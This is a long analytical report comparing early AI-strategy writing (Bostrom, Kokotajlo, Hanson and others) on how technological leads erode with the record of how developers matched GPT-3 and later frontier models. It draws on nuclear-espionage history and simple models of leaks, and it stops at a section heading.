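# How fast AI followers have caught up since 2020, and what early strategy writing expected

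## What a lead in AI is and how it can be lost

A lead in artificial intelligence is how much earlier one developer reaches a level of capability than another. In the 2010s a small group of writers on AI strategy, several of them at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, asked how long a leading AI project could stay ahead and how it might lose that lead, whether through spies, leaks, open publication, departing staff or imitation. They had little except older technologies to check their answers against, but events since 2020 now provide direct evidence. In 2020 the American company OpenAI presented GPT-3, a program that had learned from a vast amount of text to continue any passage a user gave it, and other developers later matched it. In 2023 somebody leaked LLaMA, a language model that Meta, the company behind Facebook, had shared only with approved researchers. Chinese laboratories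 have since come within months of the best American systems.

The frontier is the set of the most capable AI models at a given date. In practice, the word usually covers only models that the public can use, because outsiders can seldom measure models that developers keep to themselves. A fast follower is a developer that reaches a capability soon after the leader has shown it, usually at lower cost.

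### Leads in time and leads in ideas

The leader's lead and the follower's lag are the same period of time. The United States exploded its first fission bomb in 1945, and the Soviet Union followed in 1949. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom puts the gap at 49 months, which is both the American lead and the Soviet lag.

It is easy to tell when a follower has caught up in building bombs, but with AI models it depends on the measure, since a follower may match the leader in mathematics and still trail in writing software. One common measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which the research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single capability score. On this index, the lag is the time between the leader's model reaching a score and the follower's model matching it.

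A lead in clock time is different from a lead in knowledge, which is how much the leader knows that its rivals do not. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) argued that a leading project could hoard its discoveries and so pull further ahead. He withdrew the argument in early 2021, explaining in his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that he had confused a lead in hoarded ideas with a lead in clock time.

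He pictures two identical cars speeding up on a highway ramp, one entering three seconds after the other. The distance between them grows, but the first car is still three seconds ahead at the top. If the cars are pushed mostly by a wind that blows on both, meaning discoveries that everyone can use, the gap in seconds shrinks. A leader that has kept 100 ideas to itself is a year ahead of a follower that finds 100 ideas a year, but only about five weeks ahead of one that finds 1,000. Faster progress by everyone therefore shortens leads, even without espionage.

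### What a follower has to get hold of

Training an AI model produces a very long list of numbers, called the model's weights. The developer feeds the model text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights a little at a time to improve the model's predictions. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without repeating the training, and the weights are easy to copy. GPT-3 has 175 billion of them, which at two bytes each take up 350 gigabytes, less than many laptops can store. Running the model is harder, because a top data-centre chip of the time had 80 gigabytes of memory, and a thief would have needed at least five chips just to load it. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

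Producing a model's weights takes training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. A follower cannot copy compute, so it has to buy or rent chips, and a chip that one laboratory is using is not available to another.

Bostrom (2016), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, classes algorithms, the methods of building and training a model, as non-rival goods because any number of people can use a method at once and passing it on costs next to nothing. A better method also raises algorithmic efficiency, the capability gained from a given amount of training compute, so a follower who learns it needs fewer chips to reach the same capability.

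Data falls somewhere in between. Anyone can collect text from the public internet, but many useful data sets are private, and a follower must pay for those or build substitutes.

A rival can also hire the leader's staff and gain their tacit knowledge, the skill and judgement that documents do not convey, such as a feel for why a training run is going wrong. A rival that cannot hire them has to rebuild this knowledge by trial and error. Kokotajlo thought tacit knowledge mattered a great deal, because he believed AI research advances largely through rare, smart individuals talking face to face.

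Companies at the frontier still guard what their people know. In November 2026 the evaluation group METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. METR reported that Anthropic blacked out most of the evidence the assessors had found most informative, with the stated aim of "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Companies have other reasons for secrecy, but this stated aim fits the view that know-how is a large part of a lead.

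A follower that copies a leader's model weights gets the results of the leader's compute, data and methods, but only for one model as it stood when it was copied. The follower can use, adjust and study that model, but may still lack the chips and staff to build its successor. To keep up after catching up once, it needs the other ingredients too.

### The channels

A channel of lead erosion is a route by which followers gain what the leader has. Five come up again and again:

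- Publication puts the leader's papers, code or weights where anyone can use them.
- Demonstration shows rivals that something works and is worth the money, even if they learn nothing about how it works (the demonstration effect).
- Staff movement carries knowledge to a rival in the heads of people who change jobs.
- Imitation of outputs means putting questions to the leader's model and training another model on the answers, a technique that engineers call distillation.
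- Leak or theft lets weights or secrets out without the leader's consent, whether an insider releases them or an outsider takes them.

Writers differ on which channels can erode a lead. Ben Cottier's series *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (2022), based on case studies of GPT-3 and eight similar models, also counts replication, which means training a new model from scratch to match a known one in design and performance. But replication is what a follower does with information that has already come through a channel. A team that trains its own GPT-3 by following OpenAI's paper relies on publication, as well as a great many chips. Kokotajlo lists selling alongside leaks and spies, with good reason, since any rival can see what a product on the market does and pay to ask it questions.

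A follower can also catch up without learning anything from the leader. *Superintelligence* recounts that in the early 1970s cryptographers at Britain's communications security agency knew two of the central ideas of public-key cryptography, the method that lets strangers exchange secret messages, but did not publish them. Academics discovered the same ideas independently and published them in 1976 and 1978. The agency lost its lead although nothing had leaked, so a follower catching up doesn't prove there was a leak.

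### Why early writers cared

Early strategy writing held that a lead of a few months matters to people outside the companies mainly because of safety. Bostrom gives the example of a developer that has a fully working advanced AI but needs another six months to design, build and test a way to control it. A developer with a year's lead can do this work and still be first, but in a tight race, one that stops for six months may hand the lead to someone less careful. The more rivals are close behind, the more likely it is that at least one of them will go ahead without the safeguards. The same problem arises if safety reduces performance, for example if the safe version runs a hundred times slower.

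*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of an AI race in which each team chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI. When all the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its capability lead over the second team divided by a measure of how much the teams dread each other's success, up to a maximum of 1.

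If that is right, anything that narrows the gap makes the leader less careful. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* therefore argues that people who care about AI safety have reason to oppose espionage, even if they do not mind which laboratory wins. A lead allows caution but does not guarantee it, because the leader may use the extra months to go faster.

Early writers also had an opposing reason to care about leads. A project far enough ahead might gain what Bostrom's book calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". In his example, a six-month lead could be enough. Suppose a project needs a year to get from human-level AI to strong superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond any human mind, and starts that year six months ahead of its nearest rival. It spends the first nine months reaching the point where the AI does most of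 the work of improving itself, and the rest takes three. When the leader finishes, the rival is at month six, three months short of the point where its own progress would take off.

Losing a lead can be good if it gives more people access to AI. Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, said in a remark quoted by Bostrom that the best defence against misuse was to "empower as many people as possible to have AI". Bostrom was unconvinced, since many AI systems built from the same code could all share the same flaw. But he granted that wider access makes it harder for a small group to take control of the future.

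People still make the safety argument for having a lead. "Every month of lead will matter for safety too", wrote the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024). By late 2026, people at the laboratories were discussing how to slow down in practice. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, welcomed a proposal from his counterpart at OpenAI, Jakub Pachocki. Laboratories would adopt common limits, and each would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone. A company that stops at such a limit while others carry on loses some of its lead.

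### Checking the expectations against the record

We can compare what writers before 2022 expected of each channel with what happened. This works only if an expectation has observable implications, and most do. If followers catch up mainly through theft, they should gain on leaders with poor security and struggle to catch those with good security. If they rely mainly on published research, they should fall further behind when leaders stop publishing. If seeing a capability demonstrated is enough for rivals to reproduce it, keeping methods secret should delay them only a little, and they should start spending heavily as soon as a new capability appears.

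The worst difficulty in judging how much theft has helped followers is that successful theft may stay hidden. Outsiders know only about thefts that somebody noticed and made public, so any count is a minimum. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Kokotajlo reports that security experts at major AI laboratories tell him, of the Chinese Communist Party, "Of course we're probably penetrated by the CCP already". This is hearsay from unnamed people and establishes no particular theft, but it suggests that some insiders take little comfort from the shortage of public cases. The public record can therefore show that theft mattered in a given case, but it can hardly rule theft out. The best available check is indirect. If published methods, money and chips already account for a follower's speed, there is little left for theft to explain.

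A follower can also use several channels at once. The Soviet bomb project had spies inside the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme. It also had public information and, after August 1945, the certainty that such a bomb could work. The 49-month gap alone doesn't show how much time the spies saved. Kokotajlo uses the case to argue that spying achieves little, since the Soviets had spies and still needed four years. The channels are no easier to separate in AI, because a follower can read the leader's papers, hire its staff and query its model all in the same month.

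Defenders of the early writers will object most strongly that much of that writing was about the final approach to superintelligence, while the record since 2020 consists mostly of commercial products. Bostrom wrote of "the final stages of the race to create the first superintelligent AI". Kokotajlo imagined that the leading companies would "go quiet" and hoard what they found, living on money from investors or governments. A company that sells public access to its model does nearly the opposite, and so invites imitation in a way that a secret project would not. Stealing from it can win a share of a market, rather than the control of the future at stake in those scenarios. On this view, the record is an unfair test of the early writing, because we can't infer from how easily chatbots were matched whether a hidden superintelligence project would be easy to match.

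Early writers on AI strategy took their numbers from ordinary technology projects. *Superintelligence* looks at six races between the superpowers in bombs, missiles and spaceflight, finds gaps of one to 60 months, and concludes that a few months to a few years is typical of strategically important technology. Kokotajlo called a one-year gap between the best project and the next "normal for tech projects today", and he cited the losses of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, to support the idea that a project could go years without selling anything. Sceptics also reasoned from ordinary technology. In a guest passage in Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who doubted that a small group could get far ahead, began from the observation that new technologies usually spread through the whole world.

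The record of the 2020s bears even more directly on forecasts of leaks and spying. Kokotajlo assumed that even during a very rapid takeoff, both would be only a little more common than at present, because the people involved would still be human and would still work in companies and governments. The present rate can be estimated from the 2020s, and if it turns out much higher or lower than he supposed, his forecast has to change too. The defenders have a stronger case where a writer expected conditions to change. Bostrom thought that governments would probably try to nationalise projects on their own soil once they believed superintelligence was near, and that a powerful state might try to steal or destroy projects abroad. Those predictions cannot be tested by looking at years of competition between companies selling chatbots.

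## What strategy writing before 2022 expected

Early writers on AI strategy disagreed about whether a leader's discoveries would reach its rivals at all. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated this on the blog they shared. Yudkowsky argued that an AI able to rewrite its own code need not grow at the pace of an economy or depend on cooperation with a society of equals. Hanson saw progress as the work of many parties, each adding a little and picking up what the others had found.

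In *Surprised by Brains* (2008), Yudkowsky imagined two observers arguing about the first humans. The sceptic asks why chimpanzees, which share 95% of their genome with humans, would not keep up by trading ideas with them. The believer answers that a chimpanzee could not offer enough in return to justify the effort of explaining an idea to it. A commenter replied that among humans, inventions have spread by imitation and communication as well as by conquest, that this spread has limited how much the first inventors gained, and asked what would stop the same thing from happening again.

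Hanson raised the same point, asking why innovations found by one AI would not soon spread to others. Yudkowsky thought the answer was obvious, because the improvements that mattered would be changes to how the AI itself thought, and a human cannot simply adopt a better brain algorithm. That explains why people could not keep up with such an AI, but it does much less to explain why a second developer with a similar AI could not copy the change. Yudkowsky said only that he thought AIs were unlikely to trade such improvements with each other.

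One of Yudkowsky's own examples fits Hanson's side better. He recalled hearing that Warren Buffett or his partner Charles Munger hated technological improvements in certain industries. A company could spend a few million to cut its production costs by 30%, but its competitors would do the same, and customers would get all the savings. Yudkowsky told the story to show that profits and output are poor measures of progress in knowledge, but it also describes fast following fairly well.

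Hanson had another reason to doubt that one project would get far ahead. In a remark quoted in Katja Grace's notes on *Superintelligence*, he says that in nine years as an AI researcher he never saw a choice of architecture (a system's overall design) make a huge difference compared with other reasonable choices. He found that getting many details right mattered more. If so, a single idea is unlikely to put a project far ahead, though spies are also unlikely to find one worth stealing.

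The sceptics also expected leaders to sell. Paul Christiano, in a guest passage in the same notes, argued that a small group with a new technology will usually sell or lease it, because the technology is worth more when more people use it. He thought a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world by itself, and that such a jump was conceivable but unlikely. He made a partial exception for war, when a sale may strengthen an enemy. Even then, he expected allies to share until only a handful of factions remained. Grace doubted that leaders would weigh the choice strategically. She thought either selling or hoarding would be obviously better when the time came, but that nobody yet knew which.

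### What Bostrom thought would shorten a lead

Chapter 5 of *Superintelligence* has the fullest early treatment of how leads shrink. Bostrom compares technological competition to a bicycle race in which imitation acts as a headwind on the leader, while the followers ride in the leader's shelter. Imitation slows the leader more when intellectual property is weakly protected, and a government can slow the leader further by taxing it, seizing it or breaking it up under competition law.

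Bostrom expected imitation to help close followers more than distant ones, so a lead might become easier to keep once it is large. A follower a long way behind may not understand what the leader is doing, or may lack the equipment that the leader's newer methods require. A leader that is far enough ahead might also manage to stop leaks, or even sabotage its competitors.

Bostrom argues that technological leads have shortened as knowledge has come to travel faster. His historical examples begin with very long leads. People in China were making silk by about 3000 BC, and China kept its monopoly for more than two thousand years. Revealing the technique or exporting the worms was punishable by death. Around AD 300 a Japanese expedition captured some silkworm eggs and four girls, whom the Japanese forced to explain how to use the eggs. Europeans mastered porcelain only in the eighteenth century,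 at least a thousand years after the Chinese.

The Soviet lag with the fission bomb was one of three long gaps between the superpowers in the twentieth century. By Bostrom's rough figures, the second country was 36 months behind with the fusion bomb and 60 with missiles carrying several independently aimed warheads. The other three gaps, for satellites, human spaceflight and intercontinental missiles, were between one and four months. Those short gaps are weak evidence about copying, because no country could build a launcher from nothing within four months of seeing a rival's satellite. The second country must already have been well into its own work. The same caution applies to AI, where two companies may release similar models a few weeks apart because both started a year earlier.

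Bostrom says espionage and public information helped the laggard in many of these races. He also cites the demonstration effect and the fear of falling behind.

He also thought there was a limit to how short lags could get. Globalisation and surveillance might shrink them, but some projects would still have better staff, better leadership or better luck. If two projects take different approaches and one works better, the other might need many months to switch, even if it can watch the leader closely.

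Bostrom's claim is more plausible for a follower that has to build its own version than for one that has a finished copy of the leader's code and could run it. Even with the code, a team first has to accept that its own approach is losing, which may take a while, and the code may suit only the leader's computers. A government watching a laboratory closely may also learn a good deal without getting the code.

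The chapter describes human staff mainly as a weakness. Organisations struggle to keep trade secrets because employees have their own interests, and competitors can poach them or bribe them to inform. Bostrom observed that an AI system running its own project would have no disgruntled employees. He therefore expected staff movement to matter less once AI systems had replaced the staff, much later than the stage when companies compete to hire researchers.

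In hindsight, Bostrom gave computing power surprisingly little weight in the chapter. He wrote that AI research "requires only a personal computer", which would make it harder for governments to monitor than projects with a lot of physical equipment, and he could not rule out a lone hacker developing AI. Elsewhere in the book he allowed that the first AI to reach human level might come from a large project with expensive supercomputers, but he hardly used this possibility in explaining what protects a lead. A reader in Grace's online group concluded that a country abandoning a shared nuclear project has to build reactors and find fissile material, whereas one abandoning a shared AI project might only need to steal some thumb drives.

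### When everyone has the same ideas

Two years later, in his paper on openness, Bostrom gave computing power a much larger role. At the time, researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and the Chinese company Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences and posted it online, sometimes with the code. All four companies had also given away software for building AI systems. Bostrom called the movement of staff and interns "another important vector for the spread of ideas". Because so much was already public, he expected only a small immediate effect if laboratories also opened up their existing work.

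Bostrom's main argument about leads is that if every developer has the same algorithms, or even the same code, differences in performance will come mainly from computation and data. More developers will then be able to work near the frontier, and their ranking will depend more on who can pay. Bostrom thought computing power was fairly widely distributed, easy to buy and to some extent open to government control. He thought algorithmic breakthroughs were less predictable, and that a single company or small group was more likely to gain a large advantage from one than from controlling most of the world's computing power. He was less sure about data, because nobody knew which kind would matter most.

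A footnote gives a simple model of why publication helps small teams. In it, an AI requires k key ideas, and each researcher finds any given idea at a rate of r a year. After y years, a lone researcher has found a given idea with probability 1 − e^(−ry), and a group of n researchers has found it with probability 1 − e^(−rny). In each case, the chance of having all k ideas is that probability raised to the power k.

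An example, with numbers that are not Bostrom's, shows how strong the effect is. If ry is 0.1, the lone researcher has a 9.5% chance of finding any one idea, and a team of ten has a 63% chance. If only one idea is missing, the team is about 6.6 times as likely to succeed. If three are missing and everybody works in secret, it is about 290 times as likely. Publishing two of the three returns the ratio to 6.6. Bostrom called the model too simple to be realistic, and it leaves out computers, so it applies best where ideas are the main constraint.

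He expected that copying would take time and effort even under openness, so the originator might enjoy a short monopoly after publishing everything. He cited work by economists on absorptive capacity, the skill a firm needs to use outside research. A firm builds this skill partly by doing its own research, so one that only waits for its rivals' papers may be unable to use them.

Bostrom also suggested that leading laboratories might find it hard to stop publishing because researchers like to work where they can publish. Papers build their reputation with other researchers and with future employers. He thought this motive was probably strongest among the most capable young researchers, who have the most to gain from showing what they can do. A laboratory that stops publishing may therefore lose some of the people who would have produced its next ideas.

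### Kokotajlo's hoarding leader

Kokotajlo expected the leading companies to go silent anyway. In 2019 he argued against the view that no AI project could pull far ahead, because none could innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. Even assuming Christiano was right that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, Kokotajlo saw at least a 30% chance that a single project or AI would be able to take over the world.

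He first asked how long a lead would have to be. Iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and he thought that on several occasions in the past 300 years the strongest nation could have conquered the world as it was 30 years earlier. If history runs 10 to 100 times faster, a 30-year lead shrinks to between three years and roughly four months. He said he was no historian, and the range depends entirely on the speed-up, which he borrowed from Christiano.

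He then used a toy model to show how a project could get that far ahead without innovating faster than the rest of the world. Each project produces innovations at its own rate and either publishes or hoards each one. It can use its own hoard and everything anyone has published. Suppose the rest of the world publishes 100 innovations a year, while the leader makes 12 and its closest rival makes 10, and both hoard theirs. After a year, the leader can use 112 innovations and the rival 110. The rest of the world has produced far more than the leader, but both projects can use that output equally, so the gap between them comes only from their hoards and grows by two innovations a year.

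Kokotajlo knew that innovations also get out against the leader's wishes, through leaks, spies and products that others can copy. But he expected little more leaking and spying than in 2019, and he thought a leading project could fund itself with its backers' money for about five years. In his hypothetical scenario, the leader starts one year ahead, and spying, selling and leaks reduce the lead to six months.

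Kokotajlo recalled that England passed laws during the Industrial Revolution to keep its new technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs still smuggled out blueprints and expertise. He answered this counterexample by saying that whole economies are much leakier than AI projects. That is plausible, since a laboratory has far fewer people to watch than a country. But an AI company's staff can change jobs more easily than an eighteenth-century mechanic could emigrate. Kokotajlo said he was not particularly confident about leaks and would love to see somebody study them in depth.

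His post gives no number for leaks, so this report adds one. Suppose the leader still makes 12 private innovations a year and the rival 10, but a share L of the secrets each project holds becomes public every year. The gap between the number of secrets each holds then grows by 2 a year and shrinks by L times its previous size. It stops growing when L times the gap equals 2, so it settles at 2/L.

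| Share of secrets escaping each year (L) | Gap after five years | Gap in the long run | Long-run gap in months of the leader's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 innovations | keeps growing | keeps growing |
| 0.25 | 6.1 | 8 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 3.9 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The last two columns match because the leader makes one innovation a month. If every secret gets out within a year, the leader is never more than two months ahead. If a quarter of them do, its lead approaches eight months. If none ever do, the lead reaches 10 innovations after five years and keeps growing. Any steady leakage therefore limits the lead that hoarding can produce, and halving the leakage doubles that limit.

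If both sides' research speeds up but leaks do not, the leader gets further ahead in innovations but not in time. For example, if the leader makes 120 innovations a year and the rival 100, with L still at 1, the gap settles at 20 innovations instead of 2. The leader now makes ten innovations a month, so it is still two months ahead. Kokotajlo later said he had missed this distinction.

The ceiling also depends on both projects losing secrets to each other. Suppose the rival keeps its own secrets perfectly and steals a quarter of the leader's each year. After three years, the leader has about 28 innovations that the rival lacks, and the rival has 30 that the leader lacks. In this arithmetic, a slower project can overtake a faster one if it is good at stealing secrets and protecting its own.

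The most important omission from both versions is compute. If one developer has ten times the chips of another, it can stay ahead even when L is 1 and everyone has every idea within a year. A follower that steals everything but cannot buy chips gains very little. Compute probably affects the rates of innovation too, because researchers need chips to test ideas, so the figures of 12 and 10 may depend on who has more chips. Bostrom's openness paper, written three years earlier, is the better guide on this point.

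The arithmetic also treats all innovations as equally valuable and assumes they can be used as soon as they leak. It assumes that no two projects find the same thing, although a rival that rediscovers a secret narrows the gap without any leak. These simplifications make the model unreliable for predicting how many months ahead a real company will be. Kokotajlo pointed out that the model also omits an advantage for the leader. A project with more innovations should be able to produce new ones faster, which would widen the gap faster than the table suggests.

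### How much spying helped the Soviet bomb

Writers looked to the Manhattan Project for evidence on theft. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, a 2021 study, examines what Soviet spies took and how much time it saved the Soviet Union. Fewer than one in a thousand of the project's employees were spies, but they took about 10,000 pages of technical material. Some of it concerned the bomb's design, and much of the rest covered the machinery and plants needed to make its fuel, which had taken up most of the American effort.

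The most valuable item was the design of the plutonium implosion bomb, in which explosives squeeze a plutonium core until a chain reaction starts. Two spies supplied it separately, which gave the Soviets confidence that it was not American disinformation. That confidence mattered because the project's leaders had reason to think they would be shot if the first test failed.

The stolen design also helped the Soviets get around a shortage of good uranium ore, because it used plutonium, which they could make from their own poor ore. The simpler type of bomb needed a rare form of uranium, which they could have extracted from that ore only slowly and at greater expense. The Western Allies had tried to buy up the world's good ore, and the stolen design weakened that control. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* draws a parallel with restrictions on chips, which might work better if the rival does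 not also have secrets that help it manage without the chips.

Some of the help the Soviets received was public. On 11 August 1945, five days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the American government published the Smyth Report, its official account of the atomic bomb project. Officials thought citizens ought to know about nuclear weapons, and that the Soviets would easily learn most of what the report contained anyway. They also hoped one authorised account would stem disclosures by journalists and tens of thousands of former employees. The Soviets used it as a guide to methods of separating uranium, as a list of problems they would have to solve, and as a textbook for thousands of newly drafted engineers.

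General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought the advanced technical details needed protecting. His critics worried more about the general outline, because knowing which paths work saves a follower from trying the others. The historian Michael Gordin judges that the critics were more right than Groves. If he is correct, a leader can help followers a good deal by revealing which approach it took, even if it never releases the details.

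The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. The historian David Holloway estimates that it could have built one by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence about the American bomb. By that estimate, spying saved two to three years and cut the American lead from six or seven years to four. Holloway also stresses that Soviet physicists could use what the spies sent because they were already very good. He thinks espionage would have helped even more if Soviet leaders had given it more attention during the war.

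Gordin doubts that espionage necessarily saved the Soviets any time, because they checked the stolen data repeatedly and had to adapt it to their own conditions, which took a great deal of work. He grants that it spared them much uncertainty. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* replies that checking a design is normally easier than inventing one, which seems right, but it also concedes that Holloway's figure looks like an educated guess rather than the result of a detailed model. The time saved therefore plausibly ranges from almost nothing to about three years.

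Even at the top of that range, spying cut less than half of the delay the Soviets would otherwise have faced. Britain had sent scientists to the Manhattan Project, including Klaus Fuchs, a physicist and Soviet spy who later worked in Britain's own nuclear weapons programme. Despite their direct experience, Britain did not have a bomb until 1952. Knowledge helped both countries, but each still had to build the plants and make the fuel.

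A country that is certain it will soon have a weapon can behave differently from one that only hopes so, even if the certainty doesn't help it get the weapon sooner. Stalin refused to support a North Korean invasion of the South in 1948 but agreed in 1950, partly because he believed Soviet nuclear weapons would deter the Americans.

### Why scaling would make spying less useful

Whether the precedent carries over to AI depends on what the leader has that the follower lacks. The study of nuclear espionage links this to the scaling hypothesis, the view that existing techniques will eventually produce transformative AI if developers make neural networks large enough. If the hypothesis is right, the leader's advantage is mainly hardware and the willingness to pay for it, so there is probably no algorithm as valuable to a thief as the implosion design was. If progress depends instead on a few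 abstract insights, they would be very valuable and easy for a spy to pass on.

*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* lists several exceptions to the argument. Even if scaling is all that matters, a follower could find it very useful to know which data to use, how to process it and how to assemble the necessary computing power. Gwern Branwen, a prominent defender of the scaling hypothesis, warned people trying to replicate such work never to underestimate "the amount of tweaking and special sauce it takes". Spies who pass on 10,000 pages can include many of those details. The paper gives less attention to theft of a finished model, and its conclusion about scaling applies much better to stolen ideas than to stolen weights, which are the product of the leader's compute.

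Spies would have more trouble with tacit knowledge, such as what researchers call taste, the sense of which problems are worth working on. Researchers normally acquire it over years with a senior colleague, so a spy can't copy it from documents. A rival could bring over the people who have it, but the Soviets had difficulty trusting agents who had come back from America, which limited their usefulness. A company that openly hires a competitor's researcher has less of this problem, if any. If taste is what separates the best laboratory from the second best, recruitment should erode a lead more than espionage does.

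The study predicted that the motives for spying would change. Most Manhattan Project spies acted out of ideology, which was strong enough to outweigh the risk of execution or decades in prison. Private companies have nothing like the government's system of security clearances, and the penalties for stealing from them are lower, so money should attract more people. Nationalism might attract others, as might the belief that software should be free for everyone. According to the study, the United States was also unlikely to gain from spying between countries, because it was ahead and espionage mostly helps whoever is behind.

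### Expectations to check

These texts disagree too much to yield a single forecast, but they do contain claims that events since 2020 could bear out or contradict:

1. The best developer is a few months to a few years ahead of the next, as Bostrom and Kokotajlo both supposed.
2. A demonstration sets followers to work, with or without the details, but a follower that has to change its approach still needs many months.
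3. Once methods are public, developers with enough compute and data come close to the frontier, and those without them fall behind.
4. Ideas travel with staff and interns, so a follower that hires the leader's people should gain on it.
5. The leading companies go quiet as the stakes rise, and can afford to sell little for years. Christiano expected them to sell or lease what they had.
6. Leaks and spying stay near their level of 2019, which is low enough for a leader that hoards its ideas to pull away.
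7. Stolen secrets help most when the lead rests on a few abstract ideas, and least when it rests on scale or on the taste of the leader's researchers.

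## Case studies of how GPT-3 was matched, 2020 to 2022

After OpenAI published its GPT-3 paper in May 2020, other developers could read how the model worked, but they could not download it. Ben Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* traces how they caught up. Cottier spent about 500 hours on the research, mostly between April and August 2022, and consulted some 30 experts, about 17 of whom had worked on large language models. His findings are evidence about two of the early expectations. The first was that a demonstration prompts followers to start work. The second was that once methods are public, developers with enough compute come close to the frontier while the rest fall behind.

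Cottier counts a model as a replication only if it has the same architecture as the original and scores within 2% of it on the same benchmarks. Most followers instead did what he calls incremental research. They made a fairly small change to an existing method, such as using a larger model or Chinese training text, and got a comparable or better result. He suspects that developers prefer this to replication because a novel result gets more attention.

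He calls a model "GPT-3-like" if it predicts text in the same way as GPT-3, uses all its weights for every prediction and took at least 10^23 FLOP to train, about a third of GPT-3's compute. Seven of the nine models he studied in depth, including GPT-3, meet this definition. A wider search up to September 2022 found 13 that do.

### The order of arrival

| Made public | Model | Developer | Weights (billions) | Could outsiders get the weights? |
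|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 | No |
| May 2021 | HyperClova | Naver (South Korea) | 204 | No |
| August 2021 | Jurassic-1-Jumbo | AI21 Labs (Israel) | 178 | No |
| October 2021 | Yuan 1.0 | Inspur (China) | 245 | No |
| December 2021 | Gopher | DeepMind | 280 | No |
| December 2021 | ERNIE 3.0 Titan | Baidu (China) | 260 | No |
| February 2022 | GPT-NeoX-20B | EleutherAI, an independent collective | 20 | Yes |
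| April 2022 | PaLM | Google | 540 | No |
| May 2022 | OPT-175B | Meta | 175 | Researchers, on request |
| July 2022 | BLOOM | BigScience, an open collaboration | 176 | Yes |
| August 2022 | GLM-130B | Tsinghua University and Zhipu (China) | 130 | At first by application |

Gopher was the first model to beat GPT-3, well before its place in the table suggests. DeepMind finished training it in December 2020, seven months after GPT-3's publication, but did not publish it for another year. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) reported results above the previous state of the art on 100 tasks, 81% of the total.

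The Korean and Chinese models of 2021 are harder to compare with GPT-3. Cottier gives even odds that HyperClova was at least as powerful, because estimates of its training compute differ by a factor of ten. PanGu-alpha, a Chinese model from Huawei and several partners, had 207 billion weights but only about a sixth of GPT-3's training compute, and he is 90% confident that it was clearly weaker. Yuan 1.0 and ERNIE 3.0 Titan used about as much compute as GPT-3, from which he infers that they were probably about as good in Chinese as GPT-3 was in English. That inference is weak, because *GLM-130B* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2022) reports that its model beat ERNIE 3.0 Titan by 24% on one set of Chinese tests despite being half the size.

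Meta was the first developer to deliberately replicate GPT-3 and publish the result. In *OPT*, Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) aimed to roughly match GPT-3's size and performance, and took most of their settings from OpenAI's paper to reduce the risk of a failed run. Their model, OPT-175B, roughly matched GPT-3 on ten tasks and did worse on several others. Cottier found it about 2% less accurate than GPT-3 on average across 14 benchmarks, just within his limit for a replication, so he dated the first replication to 23 months after GPT-3. In January 2023 he added a note that OPT-175B and BLOOM were very likely significantly worse than GPT-3 overall, which would mean that replication took longer than 23 months.

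The evidence that GLM-130B matched GPT-3 is stronger. Zeng and colleagues trained it between 6 May and 3 July 2022. They reported that on LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, it scored 5 points above GPT-3, while OPT-175B scored 1.5 points below and BLOOM 8 points below. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, GLM-130B scored 0.9 points above GPT-3 and BLOOM almost 12 below.

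These are the developers' own tests, and 5% of GLM-130B's training text consisted of exercises in the style of such tests. On average across another set of 24 tasks, its lead over GPT-3 shrinks from nine points to about two when both models first see three worked examples. On one test of factual knowledge, it scored 11.7 to GPT-3's 14.6. Cottier still judged it probably better than GPT-3. If that is right, the first model that outsiders could download and that matched GPT-3 came about 26 months after GPT-3.

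### Results that waited for publication

DeepMind finished training Gopher, a better model than GPT-3, seven months after GPT-3's publication. OpenAI's lead was longer than that, because it began when GPT-3 finished training. Cottier's best guess, which he holds with low confidence, is that this happened in October 2019, which would put DeepMind 14 months behind. Meta completed OPT-175B about four months before publishing it, which would put it roughly 27 months behind on the same measure.

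Cottier estimates that OpenAI could have published four months sooner and DeepMind nine months sooner. He thinks both waited partly to delay wide access to a powerful model. Toby Shevlane's *Artefacts of Intelligence* (2022), an Oxford thesis on how AI researchers share their work, quotes a senior member of OpenAI who confirmed the delay but played it down: "But it's months, it doesn't really count." The same person described the strain of withholding a result that somebody else might publish first.

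DeepMind also kept Gopher's code, data and weights to itself. Geoffrey Irving, the last-named author of the Gopher paper, told Cottier that this was meant to limit the spread of things that could cause harm. Cottier speculates that the publication delay had the same motive. He thinks both delays slowed other developers significantly, though he does not estimate by how much. Because DeepMind did not announce Gopher for a year, outsiders had no way of knowing through most of 2021 that another laboratory had already passed GPT-3.

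### Why the second GPT-3 was cheaper

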